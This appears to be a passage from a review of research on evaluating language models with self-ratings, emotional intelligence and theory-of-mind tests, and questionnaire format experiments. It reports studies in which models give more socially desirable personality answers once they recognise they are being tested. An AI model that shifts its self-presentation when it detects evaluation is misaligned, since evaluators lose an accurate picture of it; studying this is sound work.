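| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
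| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished code did not improve the estimates and may have made them worse, although with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates before starting work averaged 99%, which left almost no room to separate easy tasks from hard ones.

Estimates made during the work changed a lot without becoming more informative. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell slightly more on the tasks where the model succeeded. In Barkan and colleagues' study, the Sonnet models' estimates had drifted upwards. The models and prompts differed between the studies, so the cause is unclear, but stated confidence evidently depends on much more than the chance of success.

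Kaddour and colleagues also told the second copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate. This lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by 11 points on code that worked and 12 points on code that failed, but made them no better at identifying failures. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates fell by 5 points on working code and 18 on failing code, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 8 and 16. The larger drops on failing code suggest the search found some real problems, though the difference was not statistically significant for either model.

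### Effort and ability as alternatives to confidence

Confidence may be the wrong thing to ask models about. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) collected seven self-ratings from 12 models on 38 tasks in eight domains, from coding to understanding people. Each model answered a question and then rated, from 1 to 10, its effort, understanding and ability, how pleasant the task was, and how the task affected its goals and self-esteem. It rated its confidence last. Effort is scored in reverse because a high rating should predict failure.

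On the standard tasks, the best of the seven ratings beat confidence by an average of 0.101 AUROC for proprietary models and 0.084 for open ones. On a harder set, the gains were 0.067 and 0.089 respectively. The best rating was usually effort or ability, while pleasantness, goals and self-esteem were of little use.

These gains are inflated because they use whichever of the seven ratings turned out best for each model, and the best of seven will often beat any single one by luck. Using effort every time gives a much smaller advantage. Averaged over 17 overlapping categories of task, its AUROC was 0.682, compared with 0.664 for confidence. Effort did better on most kinds of reasoning but worse on factual knowledge, where its AUROC was 0.683, compared with 0.825 for confidence and 0.856 for ability. This makes sense, since failing to recall a fact doesn't necessarily take more work than recalling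 it.

Effort ratings are more spread out than confidence ratings, which is the better argument for using them. The models gave the maximum confidence rating 37.3% of the time, but the minimum effort rating 6.0% of the time. On the hard tasks, effort had higher resolution than confidence in all 12 models.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also found effort better calibrated, but this result is harder to interpret because an effort rating of 3 is not a probability. To calculate a Brier score, the researchers rescaled every rating to run from 0 to 1 and reversed the effort ratings. Ratings can then look well calibrated because they happen to fall in a convenient part of the scale. The researchers noticed this with pleasantness, whose ratings clustered near the middle.

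Effort also works as a reverse-keyed item, so effort ratings should fall as the other ratings rise. They did not in the three smallest models. Directional response bias could explain this, although a model might also treat effort as desirable.

The researchers checked the rating format with four models and a small set of tasks. In one check, they replaced the numbers with ten phrases from "not at all" to "completely". Agreement with the original ratings, where 1 is perfect, was between 0.78 and 0.95 for confidence, effort and ability, but only 0.55 to 0.61 for self-esteem. In the other check, the models gave the seven ratings one at a time instead of all at once, and agreement for confidence, effort and ability was between 0.88 and 0.97. These ratings are therefore not random noise, but the checks are evidence that they are reliable, not that they are valid.

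### Ratings before the attempt

A self-rating is most useful as a warning before the model answers. In a separate experiment on the hard tasks, Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked six models to rate themselves before each question and then let them decline to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 28.2% of questions when it had to answer them all. When it could decline, it was right on 35.2% of the questions it chose to answer after rating its confidence, and 39.4% of those it chose to answer after rating its effort.

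When the researchers ranked questions by the ratings alone, effort was a worse warning than confidence in four of the six models, even though it looks like the better one here. Combining confidence, effort and ability worked better than confidence alone in five of the six.

Results on individual tests help explain Claude's improvement. On the mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, Claude declined 0.6% when it could decline without rating itself and 67% after rating its effort. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was then 3.1%, compared with 4.1% when it had to answer everything. Skipping most of a very hard exam raises accuracy across all the tests combined, even if the model can't tell which of the exam's questions it can solve. On a test of factual knowledge, Claude chose well which questions to decline. It declined 61% after rating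 its effort, and its accuracy rose from 22% to 50%, but most of that gain was already present when it could decline without rating itself.

### Visible difficulty and self-knowledge

A model's rating can predict failure without any introspection, meaning access to information about its own processing that an observer could not get from the question. A model that rated every task by how hard it looked would get a respectable AUROC on a set that mixed expert mathematics problems with simple word puzzles, because anyone can see that the mathematics problems are harder.

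Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment could not separate the two explanations, because it used only tasks that either all the original models had solved or all of them had failed. On these tasks, a rating that predicted one model's success would predict the others' equally well.

One way to check whether a model's self-ratings add information beyond the difficulty of the question is to have a separate model rate that difficulty. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the 12 models studied, rate how hard each question would be for a language model and for a college graduate. They then measured how much each self-rating added to a prediction of correctness, using a measure of fit called pseudo-R². On the standard tasks, effort added 0.088 when they controlled only for the length of the question and answer, but 0.0075 when they controlled for Opus 4.7's two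 difficulty ratings instead. For confidence, the figure fell from 0.058 to 0.0098. The drop was similar on the hard tasks.

Another model that had only seen the task could therefore provide most of the useful information in these ratings. The small remainder could be self-knowledge, or visible difficulty that Opus 4.7 misjudged. The 12 models also agreed more closely on which tasks took the most effort (0.83, where 1 means identical rankings) than on confidence (0.57), as one would expect if effort ratings mostly follow visible difficulty.

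Bhattacharyya and colleagues point to one result that favours introspection. Larger models reported less effort on the same tasks, with a correlation between model size and reported effort of −0.45 on the standard set and −0.25 on the hard set. Task difficulty alone cannot explain this. But larger models may have learned to describe tasks as easy, so the correlation is not strong evidence of introspection.

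Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, used a wider set of controls in a game where models could answer a question or delegate it. The controls included the question's length, its topic and, where available, human ratings of its difficulty. For some models, they also included the model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. This last control is particularly useful because it reflects the tested model's own estimate of difficulty.

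A stricter test would use two models, A and B, that are about equally capable but fail on different tasks:

log-odds that A is right = a + b × A's rating + c × B's rating + d × outside difficulty rating

If A's rating contains knowledge specific to A, b should be positive. If both models are only judging how hard the task looks, A's rating should add little once B's rating and the outside rating are in the equation. Experiments on privileged self-knowledge use similar comparisons.

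Another approach is to compare a model's attempts at the same task, since task difficulty cannot explain why some may succeed and others fail. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, took this approach with Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. The model stated its chance of eventual success at every step, and training rewarded it when those statements matched the outcome.

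Four versions of this training cut the model's average stated confidence from 48% to between 8% and 16%, but barely changed its success rate, which stayed at about 20% of attempts. The lower confidence figures were closer to the truth, because only 5.7% of individual steps belonged to successful attempts. Much of the improvement in calibration came from the model learning how rarely it succeeded, and it could have achieved that part by always giving the same low number.

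Discrimination also improved over the first three steps, with AUROC rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Hathidara then calculated AUROC separately between tasks and between attempts at the same task. Between tasks, it rose from 0.83 to between 0.85 and 0.90, although only one of the four gains was statistically significant. Between attempts, it went from 0.61 to between 0.59 and 0.66, with no significant improvement. The model had become somewhat better at recognising tasks it tended to fail, but not at recognising when a particular attempt was going wrong.

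In a second game, TextWorld, the comparison between attempts did improve, by 0.27 at the first step and 0.07 over the first three, but the improvement disappeared over the full game. The early improvement is still the best sign here that training can teach a model to predict more than a task's difficulty, though it comes from one small model in one game.

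## Standardised human tests that have right answers

Emotional intelligence is the ability to recognise, understand and manage emotions, and psychologists measure it with self-ratings and ability tests. A self-rating item might read "I know how to help a friend who is upset." An ability item describes a situation, and the respondent picks the best response. In one, Surbhi has started a job where nobody is particularly friendly, and the options are for her to see friends outside work, concentrate on the job, make an effort to talk to people, or leave for a better workplace.

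A model can't earn a high score on an ability test by sounding confident or always choosing the same letter. But it could have memorised an item, or recognised the type of question and given the stock answer. The answer key may also record only what experts or most people think, and the best option may be easy to spot from its tone.

### Six models on five emotional intelligence tests

*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) gave five published tests to ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times in separate conversations. The human scores come from the original validation studies, which tested between 112 and 200 people each. The guessing column gives the average score for a respondent who answers at random.

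| Test | What the respondent chooses | Guessing | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | The most effective action for someone in a difficult situation | 25% | 52% | 78% |
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | What someone most likely feels, or what caused the feeling | 20% | 60% | 78% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test | The pair of emotions someone is feeling | 20% | 67% | 85% |
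| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, regulation | Two thoughts in response to a problem at work | 50% | 56% | 86% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, management | How to respond to another person's emotion at work | 20% | 45% | 75% |

Overall, the six models averaged 81% and people averaged 56%. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest average, at 76%, and ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3 had the highest, at 84%.

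The comparison with people is less fair on the last two tests, which ask people what they would think or do. A person who honestly admits to brooding over criticism loses marks. Schlegel and colleagues say the models were instead instructed to choose the correct option.

The regulation test also rewards socially desirable responding. Every item offers two constructive thoughts, such as accepting the situation, and two destructive ones, such as blaming oneself. The constructive pair always earns full marks, so a model could score 100% by picking the two healthiest-sounding thoughts without reading the situation. Favouring one kind of answer is much less effective on the management test, whose five options represent different ways of handling conflict, including collaboration, compromise and avoidance. Each is correct in four of the 20 items, so always choosing the most collaborative answer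 would score 20%. The models' score of 75% therefore suggests that they used the details of each situation, unless they had memorised the answers.

### Who decides the right answer, and who has seen it

Experts decided which answers were correct for Surbhi's item and the rest of that test. The other four answer keys come from theories of emotion and conflict, and data also support one of them. A model trained on a great deal of psychology should choose the answers in such keys, so the scores are good evidence that it can identify what psychologists recommend. They are weaker evidence that the recommendations would work for a particular person. The tests come from Australia and Switzerland, and Schlegel and colleagues warn that the best response in one culture may not be the best in another.

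Some emotional intelligence tests instead use consensus scoring, which treats the most popular answer as the best one. This particularly suits language models, because their original training taught them to predict what people usually say. A respondent with unusually good insight would lose marks whenever the majority was wrong.

Memorisation is harder to rule out. Anyone can download the items of the first three tests in the table, while the regulation test is copyrighted. If memorised answers explained the models' lead over people, the lead should be larger on the three public tests, but it is 18 to 26 percentage points on those and 30 on the regulation test. This is only a rough check, because copyrighted text can still end up in training data and the regulation test is the easiest to answer by tone.

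Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write a new version of each test. They gave the original and new versions to 467 people, who found them about equally difficult overall. People's scores on the two versions correlated at 0.46. Other participants judged that 88% of the new situations did not closely resemble any original. ChatGPT-4 had evidently learned more than a list of items, although writing a new question is a different task from answering someone else's.

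Tests with right answers can also have low internal consistency. In these samples, Cronbach's alpha for the original tests (two of them in short form) ranged from 0.41 to 0.76, mostly below the values reported for the General Self-Efficacy Scale.

### Choosing the best option and replying well

Schlegel and colleagues argue that a model needs accurate knowledge of emotions before it can respond to them well. They add that a model could apply this knowledge more consistently than people, who get tired or distracted. But they acknowledge that real conversations are more ambiguous than test items, and that they did not test the models in conversation.

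Later research suggests that models that do well on emotional intelligence questions don't necessarily do well in emotional dialogue. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, tested nine models in Chinese and English, both on questions with right answers and in open emotional dialogue. They ranked the dialogue using Elo ratings, which are calculated from direct comparisons between models' replies. GPT-5 came second on the questions in both languages, but last in Chinese dialogue and eighth in English. Kimi K2 scored lower than GPT-5 on the questions, but came second in Chinese dialogue and first in English. Across the nine models, average question and dialogue scores correlate at about −0.25 in Chinese and −0.08 in English. Nine models are too few to rule out a moderate positive relationship, but there is no sign of one in these results.

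One conversation was about a husband who came home late to an anniversary dinner without a gift, though he had remembered a colleague's wife's birthday. Doubao, a Chinese model, put the user's unspoken hurt into words. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged the user's feelings, then offered communication frameworks and a list of options.

Despite its low ranking in dialogue, GPT-5 had the second-highest rating in English for helping users regulate their emotions. It had the lowest ratings for natural expression and for matching the user's emotion. Dialogue ratings can therefore depend on conversational style as well as skill, so replacing multiple choice with conversation doesn't remove the effect of response style.

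The answer key in *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) comes from people who talked with language models. Eleven participants had 200 conversations, recorded their own emotions and said which of several replies they preferred. Eleven models then tried to predict these judgements and drafted replies of their own. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at predicting which of two replies a participant would prefer, but it was right only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was the worst at predicting participants' yes-or-no judgements of how they wanted the model to behave. The models barely differed at naming emotions. Using participants' own judgements avoids relying on experts, but eleven people are too few to represent users in general.

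### False-belief stories and their alterations

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others know, believe or want. The standard test is the story of Sally and her ball, and language models began to pass it and similar tests a few years ago. To prevent models from answering from memory, Kosinski used 40 new false-belief tasks, written by a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

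*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changes small details that reverse the right answer. In one standard story, somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside, so they should believe it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 passed many of the original stories but failed to recognise that the altered ones no longer involved a false belief. These alterations work like reverse-keyed items in a questionnaire, because a respondent who reacts only to the nearly unchanged surface gets them wrong.

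New wording therefore protects a test against memorised answers but not against a memorised plot. Later models had the same problem. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) cites an experiment that searched for stories difficult for models. On those stories, GPT-4o was right 9% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B was never right. Adults sometimes fail altered stories too, so failing one does not prove that a respondent has no theory of mind.

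### Where recent models stand

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations because newer models might have seen the published ones. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, all of which reason at length before answering. These models got nearly everything right on the classic Sally stories and did well on five of the seven kinds of alteration, but failed almost completely on the other two. Reasoning helped, as Claude earned 10 of the 14 available points with it and 7 without.

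In one of the stories that every model got wrong, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. The intended answer assumes that Adu would see the flower on coming home. De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because the difference from the classic task is obvious only to someone who can picture the room. Claude's comment also fits the simpler explanation that it recognised the format and gave the usual answer. The intended answer is itself debatable, because readers have to infer what Adu can see.

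Models vary widely in how well they do on harder tests. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), respondents had to plan and act in false-belief tasks instead of answering questions about a story. Success rates inferred from the published differences were about 80% for GPT-5, 55% for people, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 34% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. So at least one model from 2025 did much better than people on a task it could not pass just by choosing a familiar phrase.

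Other tests use long stories with many events. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models fail these because they reason badly about beliefs or because they lose track of what has happened. A model first translated each story into a list of facts and actions. An ordinary computer program then worked through the actions and recorded the results, and the model used that record to answer the question.

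| Test | People | Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA (household actions) | 82.5% | 69.4% | 90.9% |
| MuMa-ToM (several people acting and talking) | 93.5% | 58.6% | 88.6% |
| FanToM (conversations that people join and leave) | 87.5% | 40.5% | 79.3% |

Yi and colleagues conclude that these tests mainly measure how well a model keeps track of events. But their program also recorded what each character had seen and heard, which is a large part of working out someone's false beliefs. They examined 40 errors that GPT-4o still made with the program's help, and in 27 of them the record was correct but the model reasoned wrongly from it. The tests therefore measure some reasoning about minds, though less than their names suggest.

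Evidence from inside a model supports the same conclusion. Sahin and colleagues studied the attention heads of Qwen2.5-14B, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They ran the model on pairs of nearly identical prompts, copied one head's output from one run into the other, and measured how much the answer changed. Some heads responded when a character's belief no longer matched the world, and later heads retrieved the answer.

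Sahin and colleagues then repeated the procedure with out-of-date photographs and with computer code in which a copied list kept its old values after the original changed. Mostly the same heads mattered. The pattern of effects for beliefs correlated at 0.90 with that for code and at 0.76 with that for photographs. Code has no characters or plot, so memorised stories are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The model seems to have a real but general ability to detect that a record is out of date, which it applies to beliefs. They leave open whether it also has mechanisms specific to beliefs.

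### New items, altered versions and repeated trials

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combines several remedies in one test of simple tasks, such as counting objects, following instructions and reading signs. It has no sections on emotions or false beliefs, but its method would work for both.

The researchers wrote new questions and made three altered versions of each, giving 136 families of four. They published 112 of the 544 questions and kept the rest private, so that future models could not train on them. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

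The repeated answers separate what a model can do from what it does reliably. If a model answers a question correctly in c of its six attempts, its consistency score is the chance that four attempts drawn at random from the six are all correct:

consistency = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four attempts from the c correct ones. A model that is right on five of six attempts has an accuracy of 83% but a consistency of 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the consistency scores of the four questions in a family gives the chance of getting all 16 answers right.

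The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to get a whole family right every time. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92%. If every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong, an accuracy of 97% would give a family score of about 61%. The actual scores were higher because errors were concentrated on particular questions, some of which a model got wrong every time. Averaging repeated scores, as Schlegel and colleagues did, cannot show whether a model misses the same questions each time or different ones.

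About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which has little bearing on tests of social understanding. In another 8%, which are more relevant, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the altered one, or accepted a false premise. Models from 2026 therefore still showed the habit that Ullman found in GPT-3.5.

The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the 86% does not estimate how reliable these models are in everyday use. It also does not show that the models are less reliable than people. Human testers answered 91% of the original questions correctly, but each had only one attempt and never saw the altered versions. If people had to get 16 answers in a row right, they might well do worse than the best models.

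### Human tests or tests made for AI

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop new tests for AI, because the meaning of a test score depends on the population psychologists developed the test for. They compare giving a personality test to a model with putting a heart monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

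They ask for evidence of measurement invariance, which means that a test works in the same way for different groups:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

On an emotional intelligence test, a person and a language model with equal emotional skill should have the same chance of getting each item right. If they don't, equal total scores may reflect different abilities.

There are signs that this condition fails. In Schlegel and colleagues' study, the share of people who answered an item correctly correlated at only 0.46 with the share of model answers that were correct. In Kelly and colleagues' study, human and model accuracy across types of question correlated at −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models struggled with counting objects, which people found easy. The study used questions that models had failed, which may have exaggerated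 this contrast. Still, a person's score on one kind of question is clearly a poor guide to what a model with the same score can do on other kinds.

Sühr and colleagues give the example of the bar exam, which lawyers must pass to practise. Reports that a model has passed it can encourage people to trust the model with legal work, yet a US judge sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI had invented. Few people who pass the exam would invent a case, so the exam would need to test for this only when a model takes it.

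The main argument for keeping human tests is that they allow a comparison with people, which Sühr and colleagues accept can be informative. Someone deciding whether a chatbot should answer distressed customers needs to know how well human staff handle the same messages. Claiming that models have more emotional intelligence than people requires measurement invariance, but the more limited claim that models chose the keyed answer more often does not.

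A test that wasn't designed for people can still be used to compare models with them, provided people take it too, as they did with Kelly and colleagues' original questions. A new test lacks the decades of research connecting scores to human behaviour, but that research may not apply to models anyway. Researchers would have to show that scores on a test made for AI are connected to models' behaviour, which *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* largely failed to do for its questionnaire.

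## Experiments that change the wording, order and format of questions

A model's ability to solve difficult problems and its stable dispositions, such as persistence, do not depend on whether "exactly true" comes first or last in a list of options. If a self-efficacy score changes when a researcher reverses the list, something else is contributing to the score, and knowing which changes to the prompt affect it helps identify the cause. These experiments require only different prompts, not an answer key or behavioural data.

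| Change | Explanation of the score that it tests |
|---|---|
| Paraphrasing the item | The model recognises the published wording and repeats a usual answer |
| Shuffling the items | Earlier questions and answers influence later ones |
| Reversing the scale, or relabelling the options | The model prefers a position, letter or number |
| Reversing the item | The model tends to agree, or disagree, with anything |
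| Putting one item or many in a prompt | The model gives more flattering answers once it recognises a test |
| Replacing ratings with a choice between statements | The model endorses whatever sounds good |

How much a change matters depends on how far apart the models' scores are. In Jackson and colleagues' study, self-efficacy totals with no task ranged from 10 to 31. A change of format that moved each total by a point would hardly affect the models' ranking, but one that moved some totals by six points would rearrange much of it.

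### Paraphrases and shuffled items

A model that had memorised answers to the published item "I can always manage to solve difficult problems if I try hard enough" might answer differently if a researcher reworded it as "With enough effort, I find a way through hard problems." *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) reports that larger models were generally more robust to changes in survey questions, but that paraphrasing still affected the answers of every model tested.

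Some rewordings change a question's meaning. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) rewrites a question about refugees to ask for an opinion on a policy, because neutral wording makes people less likely to give the socially approved answer. But someone can sensibly answer the two versions differently, so a change in the answers would not prove that the original answers were biased.

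Shuffling the items tests whether each answer depends on the items before it. *LLMs and Personalities* (2024) reported that shuffling the questions of two personality inventories changed models' answers substantially, although larger models were steadier. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (2025), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues extended this work to 25 open models with between one billion and 685 billion parameters. They collected more than two million responses and concluded that the instability persists.

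An apparent effect of question order can have another cause, such as a preference for the letter A. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) assigns the letters A and B to the answers both ways round, so that a preference for one letter is not mistaken for an order effect. One of its question pairs asks whether Tony Blair is honest and trustworthy, and then asks the same about Gordon Brown. The British names replace American ones from an existing survey item, which makes it harder for a model to reproduce a known survey result.

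Leaving earlier answers in the conversation has had mixed effects. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, found that it made seven models more consistent. Tosato, Lemay and colleagues (2024), in *Personality at Scale*, found that it usually made answers more variable, but made them less variable in large models that received one question at a time. Any added consistency is weak evidence of a trait, because a model can match its previous ratings.

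### Option order and labels

Much of the early evidence against using questionnaires on language models came from varying the answer options. Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli, in *Self-Assessment Tests Are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, first released in 2023, found that personality scores changed with the order of the options and with equivalent versions of the prompt. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2024) found that the order and labels of the options also affected models' answers to survey questions. Such checks have since become routine. *CAPE*, for instance, presents the options in their original order, in reverse and shuffled.

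Later studies found the same problem in some models and very little of it in others. Rupprecht and colleagues found that every model they tested favoured the last option, though to different degrees. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) used a small Phi-3 model to simulate survey respondents and reversed the response scale for half the answers. After the researchers converted those answers back to the original scale, the two halves differed by about 0.20 on a normalised scale, with the model again favouring later options. On the General Self-Efficacy Scale, whose totals span 30 points, a shift of that size would be about six points, more than one human standard deviation.

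That study took half its answers from each order so that the bias would cancel out. Balancing the orders corrects the average, but it can hide the fact that a model is ignoring the question. A model that always picks the last option scores 4 on a self-efficacy item when "exactly true" comes last and 1 when it comes first. Its average of 2.5 looks like moderate confidence. Researchers therefore need to report the difference between the two orders as well as the average.

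*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested newer models on questions that asked for a verdict. Changing which letter stood for which verdict had no effect. The researchers also asked each question 33 times per model, reversing the options in 12 of those runs. In 82.7% of model-question pairs, the model gave the same answer every time. The models favoured the first option by only 2.1 percentage points.

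OpenAI's gpt-5-mini was the exception. In follow-up questions, it favoured the first option by 15.8 points when it restated its view freely, but the last option by 23.3 points when it had to answer yes or no. Correcting for the bias in one format would therefore have increased it in the other. Position bias is no longer a good general explanation for the scores of recent models, but researchers still have to check for it in each model and format.

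### Reversed items and the tendency to agree

To detect yea-saying, the tendency to agree with every statement, researchers have to reverse the meaning of the statement. Reversing the scale doesn't detect it, because a model that agrees with everything can still choose "exactly true" wherever that option appears.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, asked six models to rate, from 1 to 7, how well 120 statements described their nature as an AI. The statements came from a Big Five questionnaire, which measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset). The researchers rescored the reverse-keyed items and compared them with the others:

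consistency = 1 − |average of ordinary items − average of rescored reverse-keyed items| / 7

Each model's score is an average over the five traits. GPT-4o scored 0.73, meaning its scores on the two kinds of item differed by about 1.9 points out of a possible six. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.33, a difference of 4.7 points. A respondent who answered 6 to every statement would have scored 0.43, so Llama's answers were even less consistent.

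A model can score low for reasons other than yea-saying or nay-saying. If it rated both "Make friends easily" and "Keep others at a distance" at 1 because neither applies to a computer program, it would look just as inconsistent.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (August 2026) measured the tendency to agree in 37 recent models in *Plausible but Not Valid*. Each model answered as a series of employees, using profiles from a Lithuanian workplace survey. For two questionnaires that mix ordinary and reverse-keyed items, the researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged the two kinds of item without rescoring them. On a five-point scale, a respondent who answers 4 to a statement and 2 to its reverse gets 0.75 and 0.25, and the average of 0.5 indicates no tendency to agree or disagree. A respondent who answers 4 to both averages 0.75, which indicates a tendency to agree.

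The models agreed slightly more than the human employees did, by an average of 0.24 human standard deviations. Individual models ranged from −0.54 for Claude Sonnet 5 to +1.26 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, and 29 of the 37 were above the human level. Meyer and colleagues' 56 models were similarly divided. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also checked 31 of their models and found that, in all of them, higher ratings on ordinary items went with lower ratings on reverse-keyed ones, so the models were not simply ignoring the reversals. But the models were playing assigned employees, and their tendency to agree may be different when they answer as themselves.

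### One item or many in a prompt

*QSTN* (2025), a toolkit for giving questionnaires to models, lets researchers start a new conversation for every item, ask the items one after another in the same conversation, or put them all in one prompt. The content is the same each time, but a model that sees many items together has more clues that it is taking a personality test.

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) tested for socially desirable responding by varying the number of questionnaire items in each prompt. They gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of one to 20 items, each in a new conversation. People generally regard low neuroticism and high scores on the other four traits as desirable. As the batches got larger, GPT-4's average scores,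 on a scale from 1 to 5, moved in the desirable direction on all five traits.

| Trait | One item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Shift in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

The average shift was 1.20 human standard deviations. A person of average standing on a desirable trait who moved up that much would pass more than a third of the population. Llama 3's answers shifted by 0.98 standard deviations. Every model that Salecha and colleagues tested shifted in the same direction, and the larger and newer ones shifted more. Paraphrasing the items, shuffling them and changing the temperature (which controls how random a model's output is) made little difference.

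Two further experiments support the idea that the models were reacting to being tested. Salecha and colleagues showed the models five random items from a personality survey. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognised the survey more than 90% of the time, PaLM 2 55% and GPT-3.5 45%. Models that recognised it more often also tended to shift their answers more. The researchers also gave GPT-4 one item per prompt and told it that it was taking a Big Five test. Its answers became more desirable, by about as much as when it saw five items at once. The second result is stronger evidence because a single item gives the model no other answers to match.

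The researchers also reworded the questionnaire to find out how much of GPT-4's shift came from a tendency to agree with items regardless of their content. The shift was 1.15 standard deviations when every item described the trait and 0.54 when every item was reversed. If seeing more items made GPT-4 more inclined to agree, all five scores would rise in the first version and fall in the second, so averaging the two versions should cancel out that tendency. The average is about 0.85 standard deviations, which is most of the original shift. The true figure could be higher, because the reversed items contained negations, and trouble with negations could have weakened the shift in that version.

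The experiment shows that the format had a very large and flattering effect on GPT-4's scores, but it does not show which of the two scores was closer to GPT-4's behaviour. Most one-item scores were close to 3, the middle of the scale, which a model might choose if it thought the question did not apply to it. Seeing 20 items might then have moved GPT-4 from a non-answer to the character its developers trained it to play. An item's wording alone can also reveal what it measures, so a model may recognise the test even from a one-item prompt.

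### Presentation and reasoning in newer models

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė ran a related comparison on five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model answered 68 items as 30 employees, with the items all in one prompt or split over three or twelve. Using three prompts instead of one moved the scores by an average of 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations of the change, depending on the model. Chance alone would produce about 0.15 with 30 respondents. Using twelve prompts had a larger effect, up to 1.26 for Llama 4 Maverick.

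The number of items in a prompt therefore still matters, but this experiment does not replicate Salecha and colleagues' result. The figures show the size of the changes but not their direction, so it is unclear whether the single prompt produced more flattering answers. The researchers had also told the models not to adjust their answers for social desirability. They think splitting the questionnaire made the models play their employee roles less consistently, because a model's answers to the other parts were no longer in its context.

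They also compared minimal and high reasoning effort in six models. Scores changed by an average of 0.21, compared with about 0.09 when the questionnaire was repeated without changes. Only GPT-5.4 (0.37) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.31) clearly exceeded that noise, and GPT-5.4's scores moved in inconsistent directions. If extra reasoning mainly helped models resist a habitual way of answering, or work out the flattering answer, the changes would probably follow a more regular pattern.

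The evidence that the flattering profile itself has lasted is better. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) reviewed Big Five studies of language models and found that most reported high openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and low neuroticism, with mixed results for extraversion. But this profile is weaker evidence of response bias than a shift between formats, because developers try to make assistants agreeable and conscientious, so the scores could be partly accurate.

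### Forced choice between equally desirable statements

In a forced-choice test, the respondent compares statements instead of rating each one. This reduces socially desirable responding only if the statements sound equally good. If the options are "Respect others" and "Dislike myself", a respondent who wants to make a good impression knows to pick the first. It is harder to fake a choice between "Respect others", which indicates agreeableness, and "Remain calm under pressure", which indicates low neuroticism, because both are admirable.

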